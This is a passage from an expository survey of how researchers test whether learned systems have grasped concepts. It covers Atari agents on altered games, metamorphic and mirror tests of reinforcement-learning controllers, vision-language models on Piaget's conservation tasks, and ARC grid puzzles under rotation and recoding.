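The human averages in the 2024 study come from as few as three people per game, and individual scores varied a lot. In Frostbite with still ice, people averaged 29,360, give or take 19,120. So the averages are only a rough guide to how much easier a variation is.

In Pong, the contrast between people and agents is also weaker than it looks. People scored −13.7 on the original and −12.2 against the lazy opponent, so they improved slightly at best and still lost heavily. The failing agents scored about the same against the lazy opponent, −12.6. These scores show that the agents' excellent play in the original game depends on the opponent's movements and that people's weaker play doesn't, but they don't show that people return the ball better than the agents do.

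Percentages hide the difference in starting scores. Random play scores about −20 in Pong, and the people started only about six points above that, so their gain of 1.5 points counts as an improvement of nearly a quarter. Agents near the maximum score have little room to improve but can lose many points. They may also rely on timing too exact for any person, and lose that advantage when anything in the game changes. When all the cars in Freeway moved at one speed, the agents fell from well above the human score to just below it.

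People also keep learning while they play, so a person can learn from losing the first ten points to a lazy opponent. The agent can't, because the tests freeze it after training. This difference in ability is arguably important, but being able to learn during play isn't the same as having had the right concept from the start.

### Narrow training or a missing concept?

An agent trained on ordinary Pong has never seen a paddle stand still while the ball flies away from it. Neural networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar input, so the agent might fail even if it had been following the ball. On this view, the test shows only that its training was narrow.

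Unfamiliarity may not fully explain this, because the masked agents still won 21–0 against an invisible opponent, which is just as unfamiliar. The decision tree is more direct evidence because anyone can see that it uses the opponent's height, but it belongs to a different kind of agent. For the pixel agents, the best check would be whether their paddles follow the opponent's to the wrong height and stay there, which can't be determined from the score.

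Some failures clearly come from gaps in training. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) studied small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, using agents that store a separate value for every combination of situation and action. These agents can't generalise, because what they learn about one situation doesn't change their values for any other. The researchers made 60 variations by changing the layout, the behaviour of the ghosts or the opponent's paddle, or the probabilities of what happens next. On each variation, they compared agents trained on it with agents trained on the plain game.

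In many cases, agents trained on the plain game did as well as or better than agents trained on the variation. They did worse when they hadn't explored the same situations and actions. A change in the rules therefore doesn't have to hurt an agent, even one with no concepts, as long as it has already been in the situations that come up. Passing a mild variation may show only that training covered those situations.

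Delfosse and colleagues (2025) answer the objection that the test is too hard by pointing out that people who know the original game at least keep their scores when it gets easier. A player with the right understanding therefore wouldn't need to have seen the new version. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the agents' training could have produced that understanding. People already know what a road is when they first play Freeway, and that a parked car won't run them over, whereas the agents start with only the screen and the score.

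In Pong, at least, the two explanations are compatible. During training, the opponent's paddle always followed the ball, which is probably why the agent didn't learn to track the ball by itself. By the working definition, an agent that can follow the ball only while the opponent does so has the concept to a low degree, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, which here seems to be training in which the agent can't rely on the opponent's paddle.

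### Rebuilt games and wider training

Memory edits can change only what the game keeps in memory, so they can't change Kangaroo's ladders, for example. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games so that testers can change any rule or picture with a few lines of code. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games and tested them on the variations without further training. The agents scored lower on most of the variations. In several games, changing only how the objects looked was enough to make agents that took pixels as input fail.

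Some variations make a game easier, for example by slowing the asteroids, but others shrink the paddle in Breakout, hide two thirds of the screen behind fog, or punish the player for shooting. An agent that keeps shooting after the rules change to punish it is following the goal it was trained on, having received no information about the new one. The researchers acknowledge that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommend reporting the different kinds separately. The overall average is therefore weaker evidence about whether an agent has learned a concept than the results for particular simplifications are.

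The rebuilt games also run fast enough for an agent to play 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on a single graphics processor, which makes it practical to train on many variations at once. Delfosse and colleagues (2026) propose such training as a way to prevent shortcuts but don't test it. A convincing test would have to leave whole kinds of variation out of training, since KataGo learned to handle the rings of stones it had trained on and then lost to rings of a different size. A Pong agent trained against lazy, fast and invisible opponents might still follow something that moves with the ball instead of the ball itself.

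## Software-testing methods applied to learned controllers

The Atari study compared agents with people to show that a simplified game was easier. In some tasks, a tester can instead prove, without human players, that one situation is no harder than another.

A learned controller is a policy that steers a vehicle or a robot, usually in simulation. Its crashes aren't always mistakes, because it sometimes starts from a position where no controller could avoid one. Before calling a crash a bug, a tester needs proof that a better controller would have avoided it, and getting that proof normally means solving the task first. This is the oracle problem again, and software-testing researchers have tried several ways to get around it.

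### Failing the easier version

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, compare a controller's results from two starting states, one easier than the other. A state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy that starts from s, some policy that starts from t avoids failure at least as reliably. Let P(π, s) be the chance that the policy π fails from s, and P\*(s) the lowest chance that any policy can achieve. If t relaxes s, then P\*(t) is at most P\*(s). So if π fails more often from t than from s,

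P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t),

and π fails from t more often than it needs to. The tester never has to work out P\*.

One of their tasks is a two-lane motorway on which the other cars never change lane or speed. Removing a car ahead of the controller gives an easier state, because a driver could make exactly the same decisions as before and still not crash. If the controller gets through with the car there and crashes without it, the crash was avoidable. The whole test runs like this:

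1. Collect varied starting states by taking a few random steps from known ones, and keep a new state only if it differs enough from those already collected.
2. Run the policy from each state, with the random events (such as which cars join the road) fixed in advance.
3. If the policy fails, make the state slightly harder and run it again with the same random events. Try up to 500 harder versions.
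4. If it succeeds from any of them, record the original failure as a bug.

The changes have to be small. A policy that crashes in light traffic will probably also crash in very heavy traffic, so comparing the two would reveal nothing.

| Task | Easier state | Harder state | Bugs found per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: drive without crashing | Remove a car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance | 71.2 |
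| LunarLander: land a spacecraft on its legs | Lower the ground | Raise the ground | 59.1 |
| BipedalWalker: walk on two legs | Smooth the ground | Roughen the ground | 13.3 |

The counts are averages over eight runs of up to 24 hours each. Highway is simple enough to solve exactly. The true average there was 79.8, so the method found about nine in ten bugs. Running the policy 50 times from each state to estimate its chance of failure revealed 553.2 faulty states out of a true 588.7. In LunarLander, a separate search showed that at least half of the failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a mistake would have greatly overstated the number of mistakes.

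The proof depends on the tester judging correctly what is easier. If the tester removes a car from the motorway, the decisions that worked before still work. Lowering the ground beneath a spacecraft probably makes the task easier too, but the argument is less direct, because the spacecraft has further to fall and its pilot has to do something different with the extra time.

A controller that gets through heavier traffic but crashes in lighter traffic can't be tracking the danger from other cars consistently. The test doesn't reveal what the controller tracks instead. The test also finds no bugs in a controller that always crashes, because that controller never succeeds from the harder state.

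In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) later used the faulty states as starting points for training. This reduced the number of bugs clearly in two of six tasks and slightly in two more, with mixed results in the other two. People still had to design the easier states by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to generate them automatically for classical planning problems, where a formal description lists every possible action and its effects.

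### Extending a controller's own rules

Relaxation can show that a controller made an avoidable mistake, but not what it had failed to learn. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) present LEGIBLE, a four-step method that connects each weakness to a rule people can read.

1. Record the policy's choices over 600 games and extract rules from them. One standard program estimates which features of the situation influenced the choices, and another looks for short rules that predict them. The researchers keep only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply at least 1% of the time.
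2. Extend each rule by a known symmetry.
3. Let the policy play again, but enforce the extended rules. A rule for an action overrides the policy's choice, and a rule against an action removes that option.
4. Compare the average scores with and without the rules. If the score is significantly higher with them, count a weakness.

In Pac-Man, one extracted rule was not to go north when there is a wall to the north. Rotating it by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives the equivalent rules for east, south and west. Walking into a wall wastes a turn and loses a point, so all four rules are good ones. A policy that had learned the concept of a wall would already follow them, so enforcing them would not change its behavior.

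On two of the levels, the score rose when the researchers enforced the extended versions of a very similar rule, which applied only when the nearest food wasn't to the north either. On the full-size level, they found that the policy had rules against moving into walls in some of the other directions, but these rules applied only under extra conditions, so by the working definition the policy had the concept of a wall to a degree.

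A Pac-Man maze doesn't look the same after a quarter turn, so a tester can't rotate the game and expect the rotated move. Rules about the agent's immediate surroundings may still extend to other directions, but some won't. For example, going north towards food might be wise in one corridor, while going east towards food leads into a dead end. LEGIBLE therefore uses the score to check whether an extended rule is right.

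The experiments tested policies on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Those on the driving tasks extended rules from left to right and from one nearby vehicle to another. Other interventions used random rules of similar length or random changes to the policy's actions. The table shows how often each kind of intervention raised the score significantly.

| Tasks | Rules extended by symmetry | Random rules | Random changes to actions |
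|---|---|---|---|
| Six Pac-Man levels | 8–16% | 0–4% | 0–2% |
| Five driving tasks | 5–16% | 0–24% | 1–9% |

The Pac-Man results are good evidence that the policies had missed a symmetry, because random rules hardly ever helped. The driving results are weaker evidence. In three of the five tasks, random rules raised the score more often than symmetrical ones, so a higher score there shows that the policy had room to improve, but not that it had failed to extend a rule. The lowest figure, 5%, could also be due to chance, since the significance threshold was 5%.

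Combining the helpful rules raised the average score on the full-size Pac-Man level from 1,591 to 2,014. Training for twice as long instead did not improve the score, which was 1,552. In a fast motorway task, the rules raised the score from 48 to 194, while longer training raised it to 74. At a road junction, the rules raised the score only from 11.5 to 12.7.

### Nudges and repeated runs

*MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine relations intended to work for any controller, whatever its task. They cover single actions, several consecutive steps, and whole episodes.

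One of the single-step relations nudges the starting state very slightly and requires the controller's action to stay nearly the same. If the action is a quantity, such as engine thrust, the requirement is

‖a₁ − a₂‖ < τ,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two actions and τ is the tolerance. If the controller can only choose from a list, such as left or right, the two choices must be identical.

A whole-episode relation compares two runs of the controller from the same state and requires their reward sequences to differ by less than a tolerance. The rewards can differ because the simulation includes random noise, which a good controller corrects for but a faulty one may not. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, gives an example from CartPole, the task of balancing a pole hinged on a cart. It uses a similar relation that compares positions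 and speeds instead of rewards. A controller with one disabled neuron balanced the pole on the first run, but on the second run, from the same start, it kept pushing the wrong way and the pole fell.

The relations rest on three assumptions:

- The environment is Lipschitz continuous, which means that small differences have limited effects. If two states are a distance d apart and the controller takes the same action in both, the next states are at most L·d apart, for some fixed number L. The same goes for the rewards.
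- The controller is memoryless and deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state. The researchers ensured this by making it take its most probable action every time.
- All the randomness comes from noise in how one state leads to the next.

The check of the first assumption covered only the smooth parts of the physics and left out abrupt events, where small differences matter most. For example, a spacecraft that comes down slightly too fast can crash instead of landing.

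A policy can change its action abruptly even when the physics is smooth. Any controller that can balance a pole must push left in some states and right in others, so a tiny nudge across the boundary between them changes its action. No working controller can therefore satisfy the strict version of the nudge relation everywhere. The original CartPole controller passed every test, presumably because none of the starting states was close enough to the boundary.

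### Detecting damaged controllers

To find out whether the relations catch faults, Li and colleagues deliberately damaged working controllers, a method software engineers call mutation testing. For example, they added noise to a network's weights, switched off neurons or removed whole layers. They tested 80 damaged controllers for each task and counted a controller as detected by a relation if it broke that relation on any of 100 pairs of runs. On average, each relation detected 73% of the damaged controllers in CartPole, 93% in LunarLander and 87% in BipedalWalker. Every damaged controller broke at least one of the nine relations.

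| | CartPole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the original controller | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| Tasks completed by the damaged ones, on average | 7% | 42% | 21% |
| Damaged controllers that completed fewer tasks than the original | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Damaged controllers detected, average per relation | 73% | 93% | 87% |

Most of this damage was severe. In CartPole and BipedalWalker, more than half of the damaged controllers never completed the task. Counting completed tasks would have identified more of them than the average relation did, although some of those differences may be due to chance. The best relation, which compares rewards over two runs from the same start, detected 96% or 97% of the damaged controllers in every task. A more demanding benchmark would use controllers that still score well but have lost a specific ability, such as recovering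 from a lean to the left.

The tolerances limit the interpretation of the results even more. Li and colleagues did not know the tasks well enough to choose tolerances by hand, so they tuned them automatically. The program started each tolerance at zero, loosened it whenever the original controller broke the relation, and otherwise tightened it slightly. The aim was for the original controller never to fail, because the procedure assumes it is correct.

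Suppose the original controller has a fault and changes its thrust by 0.4 in response to a harmless nudge. Tuning will raise the tolerance to at least 0.4, so any later controller that overreacts by less than that will also pass. A violation shows that a controller behaves less consistently than the one used for tuning, and a pass shows that it is about as consistent, but neither result shows whether the original had learned the right thing. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend tuned tolerances only for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a program has faults that the old one didn't have.

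### A mirror test with numbers

None of the nine relations involves symmetry, so a controller that favours one side could pass them all, but a mirror test can catch it. CartPole's state consists of the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ (in radians) and angular velocity ω. A left-right mirror changes the sign of all four, and the controller should then push the other way.

Take an invented controller that computes

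z = 0.5x + v + 10θ + 2ω + b

and pushes right if z is positive and left if it is negative. The constant b is a bias, which ought to be zero. Suppose training has left it at 0.1.

| State | x | v | θ | ω | z | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.05 | Right |
| A mirrored | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.85 | Left |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 | −0.01 | 0.14 | Right |
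| B mirrored | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.004 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Right |

The controller passes on A and fails on B. The two values of z in each pair should add up to zero but add up to 0.20, which is twice the bias. This error is small compared with the values for A and large compared with those for B.

The failure on B may not matter. When all four numbers are zero, the state is its own mirror image, so a controller that must push left or right will fail the test there whichever it chooses. The flawless tic-tac-toe player had the same problem replying to a lone X in the centre. Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023), in *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, call such states neutral. They leave out a zone around these states when training robots to behave symmetrically, and a tester can do the same.

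The test for whether a state is in the zone is to take the difference between each number in the state and its mirrored version, divide it by how much that number usually varies, and average the results. If the four numbers usually vary by 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3, state A scores 2 and state B scores 0.18. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep A and drop B.

The tester should choose the cut-off based on how large a bias would do harm. If the other three numbers are zero, a bias of 0.1 affects the push only when the pole is within 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) of upright. The usual version of the task lets the pole lean 12 degrees before the episode ends, so this bias hardly matters. A bias of 1 would affect the push up to 5.7 degrees from upright, nearly half the permitted lean. With that bias, z is 1.95 for A and 0.05 for its mirror image, so the controller pushes right both times and fails on a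 state that the cut-off keeps. If the tester had instead loosened the tolerance until the second controller passed, both controllers would have passed.

A controller that pushes the wrong way in every state would also pass, although it would drop the pole almost at once.

### When the controller should break the symmetry

If a steady wind pushes the cart to the left, the controller should favour pushing right to compensate. A bias of 0.1 might be exactly what it needs, and an unbiased controller would then perform worse. The biased controller would still fail the mirror test, because the test mirrors the cart and the pole but not the wind.

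If the controller can sense the wind, the tester can mirror that reading too. Such a controller could use −0.05W in place of the constant b, where W is the wind and is negative when the wind blows left. When W is −2, this term adds 0.1 and z is 1.05 for state A, as before. In the mirrored state W is 2, so the term subtracts 0.1 and z is −1.05, exactly the negative of its value for state A, and the controller now passes.

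D'Alonzo and Russell (2022), in *Symmetry Detection in Trajectory Data for More Meaningful Reinforcement Learning Representations*, tested for symmetry in the flights of a simulated drone that flew to targets in varying winds. They reflected the wind along with the drone's position, its velocity and the targets, and trained a second network to tell reflected flights from real ones. If the network can do no better than guessing (50% accuracy), the flights are symmetrical. The flights were symmetrical under horizontal reflections but, because of gravity, not when turned upside down.

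The same researchers tested two policies for a robot arm that pushes a ball to a target. For one policy, the network was right 50% of the time, so the policy's movements were symmetrical. For the other, it was right 55% or 56% of the time, and the researchers noticed that this policy tended to swing the arm anticlockwise, although nothing in the robot's surroundings favoured that direction. The tendency is harmless if both directions work equally well.

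Wear and uneven floors are harder to handle, because the controller often can't sense them and the tester has no sensor reading to mirror. Abreu and colleagues compare the problem to throwing crumpled paper into a bin. One arm is stronger than the other, so the two arms need different muscle commands to produce mirror-image throws. For a robot with a worn motor, a tester can therefore compare results instead of actions. A fair test is whether the robot recovers equally well from leaning left and leaning right, even if it has to push harder on one side.

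Forcing a controller to be symmetrical can make it perform worse. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, trained agents to reach a goal on a grid. The agents observed their own position and the goal's, but not the obstacles, and a path that was clear in one direction might be blocked after a quarter turn. As the researchers added obstacles, the performance of exactly equivariant agents fell much faster than that of the others. On a simulated robot arm that could hit objects and reach its joint limits, training exactly equivariant agents became unstable or collapsed. But on a swimming robot whose body and surroundings were almost perfectly symmetrical, exactly equivariant agents were among the best.

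A few obstacles can do widespread damage because the value of each state depends on the states that can follow it. If wrongly assuming symmetry causes an error of at most δ in a single step, the error in the estimated values can be as large as

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight that the agent gives to rewards one step later. With a γ of 0.99, the error can grow a hundredfold.

Chang and colleagues reduce the harm from imposing a symmetry where it doesn't hold by training two networks to predict what happens next, only one of which is forced to be symmetrical. Where the predictions differ unusually strongly, the symmetry has probably broken down, and the agent switches to a policy that isn't forced to be symmetrical. A tester could use the same comparison to exclude states where a mirror test would be unfair.

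## Vision-language models and the conservation of quantity

In the tests described so far, the tester altered the input in advance, and the system saw only the result. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget let children watch the change and then asked them whether the quantity had changed. Researchers have given his tasks to vision-language models, at first in their original form and later with matched controls.

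### Piaget's poured water

An adult shows a child two identical glasses holding the same amount of water, then pours the water from one into a taller, narrower glass. A five-year-old will often say that the tall glass now has more water, because the water is higher, while an eight-year-old will usually say that the amount is still the same. Piaget credited the older child with a concept, the conservation of quantity, because the child's judgment is invariant under pouring, a concept-preserving transformation that changes only the water's appearance. He used the same design for number (by spreading out one of two equal rows of counters), for length and for lumps of clay.

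Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, note that psychologists accept these results, which many experimenters have repeated, but disagree about what they mean. Piaget thought that children who conserve must also understand compensation, in this case that the water is higher because the glass is narrower. But in a 1971 experiment they describe, 11 of 15 children passed a conservation test, and only 6 of them also passed a compensation test. Some children may instead reason that nobody added or removed any water, which is just as correct.

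The best-known objection to the conservation task is that children may misunderstand the question. The adult asks whether two rows have the same number of counters, deliberately rearranges one row, and asks again. A child might reasonably think the second question is about whatever the adult has just changed, such as the length of the row. In 1975, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson tested this idea by having a "naughty" teddy bear mess up the counters instead. JoVE, a journal that films experiments, presents a small study based on theirs, with 20 children aged four to six. The children answered correctly 12% of the time when the experimenter made the change and 62% of the time when the bear did.

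The objection explains only part of the failure, since the children were still wrong more than a third of the time with the bear. The bear version also has a weakness, because the right answer is always "the same", which the child has already said once before the bear appears. A child who was watching the bear instead of the counters could pass by repeating it. To rule this out, the bear would sometimes have to remove a counter.

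### Models that always hear the same kind of question

The first version of the test for models also had this weakness. In *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024) turned Piaget's tasks into sets of three pictures, taken before, during and after the change. GPT-4o answered 97% of them correctly, and the researchers concluded that vision-language models can often recognise that a physical change is reversible, which Piaget considered essential to conservation.

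GPT-4o did much worse on single pictures of the final arrangement, answering 31% of questions correctly overall and 22% of those about number. When it was wrong about number, it always chose the shorter, more tightly packed row, whereas young children choose the longer one. The researchers took this to mean that the model understood conservation but not the idea of more and less.

A simpler explanation is that the model answered "the same" whenever the question described a process. The quantity never changed in the three-picture tasks, so a model could score 97% this way without comparing any quantities.

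### Changing the quantity as well

ConservationBench, a later test by some of the same researchers, can distinguish between these explanations. For *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same, 48 for each of four quantities. For each video, they also filmed a control with the same objects and setting in which the quantity changes.

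| Quantity | Conserving video | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The experimenter spreads out one of two equal rows of coins | The experimenter also adds a coin to that row |
| Length | The experimenter moves one of two equal straws | The straw is extendable, and its length changes too |
| Volume | The experimenter pours all the liquid into a glass of another shape | Some of the liquid stays in the first glass |
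| Size | The experimenter reshapes a lump of playdough | Some of the dough stays in the experimenter's hand |

The models saw each video as a series of still frames. For the coins, they had to choose whether the two rows in the final image had the same number, the upper row had more, or the lower row had more. Luo and colleagues used five numbers of frames, three ways of choosing the frames and four wordings of the question, which gave 60 versions of each of the 384 videos, or 23,040 questions.

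They also reported strict pair accuracy, which gives a model credit only if it answers correctly on both a conserving video and its control. Three simple rules show what this adds:

| Rule | Conserving videos | Controls | Average | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "the same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always say that the spread-out row has more (coins only) | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

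Always saying "the same" is an extreme case of excessive invariance, like the classifier that gives every image the same label. Always choosing the spread-out row is the young child's mistake, and it happens to be right on every coin control, because that is the row with the extra coin. Someone who guesses has a one in three chance on each video, so the chance of getting both right is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. (A later section works out what paired tests can prove in general.)

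### What the models did

Luo and colleagues tested 112 models, whose average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%. Six people who answered a sample of 864 questions averaged 98%. On pairs, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%, which is worse than guessing. The table shows the four models with the highest averages and three weaker ones that illustrate different answer patterns.

| | Conserving videos | Controls | Average | Pairs |
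|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 83.0% | 46.4% | 64.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 63.7% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 60.4% | 37.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 49.4% | 1.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus | 0.7% | 51.5% | 26.1% | 0.3% |

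InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, which has about a billion parameters, had the highest score of all 112 models on the conserving videos. It scored well because it answered "the same" to almost everything, as its score on the controls shows. InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus almost never gave that answer, and on the controls it picked the right direction of change about half the time, which is chance level.

LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B scores close to chance on each half, but it got no pairs right, whereas random guessing would get about 11%. Perhaps it always chose the same letter, which could never be right for both videos in a pair if the answers came in the same order.

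Across all the models, scores on the conserving videos and the controls had a correlation of −0.51, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. This would happen if the models differed mainly in how readily they answered "the same", because giving that answer more often raises the score on the conserving videos and lowers the score on the controls.

Luo and colleagues compare all these scores with 33.3%, the chance level for a single question. That is too high for pairs, where guessing gets 11.1%. Only three models scored above 33.3% on pairs, but 27 scored above 11.1%. For the average, 33.3% is too lenient, since a model can get 50% by always saying "the same". Only 19 of the 112 models did better than that.

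The strongest models clearly used the videos. A model that ignored them would say "the same" equally often on the conserving videos and the controls. Gemini said it on 94% of the conserving videos but on at most 56% of the controls, because it answered the other 44% correctly. The gap is at least 38 percentage points for Gemini, 29 for Doubao, 27 for GPT-5 and 21 for Claude, compared with about 97 for people. By the working definition, these models could track a quantity to some degree, but far less reliably than a person.

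All four of those models date from 2025. Their successors are much stronger, but no ConservationBench scores for the newer models seem to be available. Gemini's 41% on pairs therefore shows what the best model tested could do at the time and shouldn't be treated as the current limit.

### The same results without the controls

Without the controls, Gemini and GPT-5 would have scored over 90%, close to people, and would have seemed to understand conservation. A model with a billion parameters would have ranked first, which would have suggested that conservation is easy enough for a small model to learn.

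Model size explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on the conserving videos, but about 24% on the controls, where the quantity changed. Larger models were somewhat better at noticing the change, and a test that used only conserving videos would have missed this improvement.

The controls also narrow the gap between the leading models. Claude was 19 points behind Gemini on the conserving videos but only 4 points behind on pairs, because Claude answered "the same" less often and was slightly better at detecting changes.

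### Where the bias comes from

To find out whether the preference for "the same" came from the videos or from the question, Luo and colleagues replaced every frame with a plain white image. A video and its control come with the same question, so the models could no longer tell them apart. The 62 models in this test still mostly said "the same". They gave this answer in 86% of the cases where they had given it with the real video, and in over 70% of the cases where they had said the quantity changed. With no images at all, the figures were 74% and just under 70%.

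So the words alone were enough to produce the bias. The models averaged only about 60% on the real conserving videos, so they answered "the same" less often when the video showed that nothing had been added or removed than when they had no visual information. The videos affected their answers, but often in the wrong direction.

It is less clear whether the models were biased towards assuming that quantities don't change or towards agreeing with the question. All four wordings ask whether two quantities are the same, so the answer "the same" always begins with "Yes". Asking half the questions the other way round ("Is the amount different?") would separate the two biases. Piaget's critics similarly suspected that children's answers depended more on the question than on the counters.

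Luo and colleagues also explained the concept to 12 models, telling them that the question was about conservation, "the understanding that physical quantities remain invariant under transformation despite changes in appearance". Depending on the quantity, accuracy was 68% to 86% on the conserving videos and 1% to 13% on the controls. They take this as evidence that the models hadn't simply misunderstood the task. But the explanation practically gives the model the answer "the same", which is wrong for every control. A neutral explanation would have been that the amount might or might not have changed.

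With written descriptions of the videos, the models still mostly answered "the same" for coins and straws, but they now nearly always answered that the amount of liquid or dough had changed. Their accuracy on the conserving videos was about 1% for liquid and 4% for dough, while on the controls it was 80% and 68%. If the models had firmly learned that pouring preserves volume, a description of pouring shouldn't have reversed their answers.

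The descriptions may have contributed to the low scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote them, and it answered only 22% of the controls correctly when tested itself. People checked the descriptions, but an accurate description can still omit the liquid left in the first glass. Low scores with the descriptions therefore don't prove that the models would reason badly if they had all the facts.

### More frames

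Increasing the number of frames from 3 to 16 made no reliable difference, even for the 15 best models, which suggests that the models did not fail because they saw too little of the action. For liquid and dough, evenly spaced frames worked better than frames that people had picked to show the essential stages. Asking the models to first describe what happened and then answer lowered their accuracy on coins and straws.

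Luo and colleagues conclude that the models can't combine information over time. The results for liquid and dough support this, because nobody can compare the amounts in two differently shaped glasses from the levels alone. A viewer has to notice whether all the liquid was transferred.

The coins and straws are weaker evidence, since the final frame contains everything needed to answer. If one row has five coins and the other has six, it doesn't matter how they got there. A model that says the rows have the same number has miscounted or hasn't used the picture, and neither mistake is much evidence about whether it understands transformations. GPT-4o's poor results on single pictures in the 2024 study also suggest that comparing two rows was hard for models of that period.

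An analysis of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, offers a possible explanation for its errors. On controls, where the quantity did change, the model was more confident when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it correctly spotted the change. It also gave more weight to the first frame when it made this mistake. The model may be registering the starting amount and not updating it, but the researchers call the analysis preliminary and haven't tested whether the extra weight causes the error.

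In one control, the experimenter pours only part of the liquid from the left glass into the right one. In its written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentions that the liquid seems to have been divided between the glasses. The model then compares the starting level in the left glass with the final level in the right glass, finds them about equal, and answers that the amounts are the same. But it also describes the left glass as about as full at the end as at the start, which would mean that the liquid in the right glass came from nowhere. Applying conservation to this description would have shown that it contained an error.

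## Grid puzzles built around named concepts

In the conservation tests, the question specified which quantity to compare. The AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver has to find the relevant concept itself. It sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

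### A puzzle about inside and outside

Language models usually receive the grids as digits, one for each of ten colours. Here is one pair from an invented puzzle, in which 0 is black, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

```
Input            Output
0 0 0 0 0 0 2    0 0 0 0 0 0 2
0 4 4 4 4 0 0    0 4 4 4 4 0 0
0 4 2 0 4 0 0    0 4 3 0 4 0 0
0 4 0 0 4 2 0    0 4 0 0 4 2 0
0 4 4 4 4 0 0    0 4 4 4 4 0 0
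```

The intended rule is that red cells inside the yellow frame turn green. The pair also fits other rules, such as "turn the leftmost red cell green", so the solver needs more pairs to rule those out.

A tester can make exact variations of this puzzle by rotating or reflecting all its grids, or by exchanging colours throughout. If D stands for the example pairs, x for the test grid and f for the solver, the requirement is

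f(g·D, g·x) = g·f(D, x).

The examples need the same transformation as the test grid because some rules change with it. After a quarter turn clockwise, "move everything up" becomes "move everything right", and the turned examples show the new direction, while "inside" stays the same. A puzzle with four colours can be coloured in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways, and the eight symmetries of the square give up to 40,320 versions.

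The other kind of variation is a new puzzle that shares only the concept. For example, one puzzle might require deleting everything outside a frame, and another might require counting the cells inside it. No metamorphic relation connects the answers to such puzzles, so solving one and failing another isn't inconsistent. A system that fails the counting puzzle may have failed because it can't count.

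New puzzles and new test grids can still reveal mistakes that exact variations miss. For example, a solver could recolor the leftmost red cell green in the original puzzle and the topmost one green after a 90-degree rotation. The second rule fits the rotated examples as well as the first fits the originals, so the solver would be perfectly equivariant without using the idea of a frame.

### Rotated and recoloured grids

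Early GPT models had trouble with rotation. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) describes an experiment that rotated puzzles, making horizontal objects vertical and vertical objects horizontal. The models did much worse when an object's cells weren't next to each other in the text. They received each grid row by row, so a horizontal line was a run of identical digits, while a vertical line was scattered across several rows. No comparable rotation test of a recent frontier model seems to be available.

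In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested recoding by replacing the ten digits with symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. On ARC's public evaluation puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, the model scored about 23% in both runs with digits, and 17% and 13% with symbols.

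The digits are only labels, so a solver that relied on the rule alone should perform just as well without them. The researchers suspect that the model had become too used to the standard digits from training on ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) supports this by reporting that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. But rows of punctuation may simply be harder for a model to read. Swapping the digits with one another would separate the two explanations, because it would recolour the grids but keep the text as digits.

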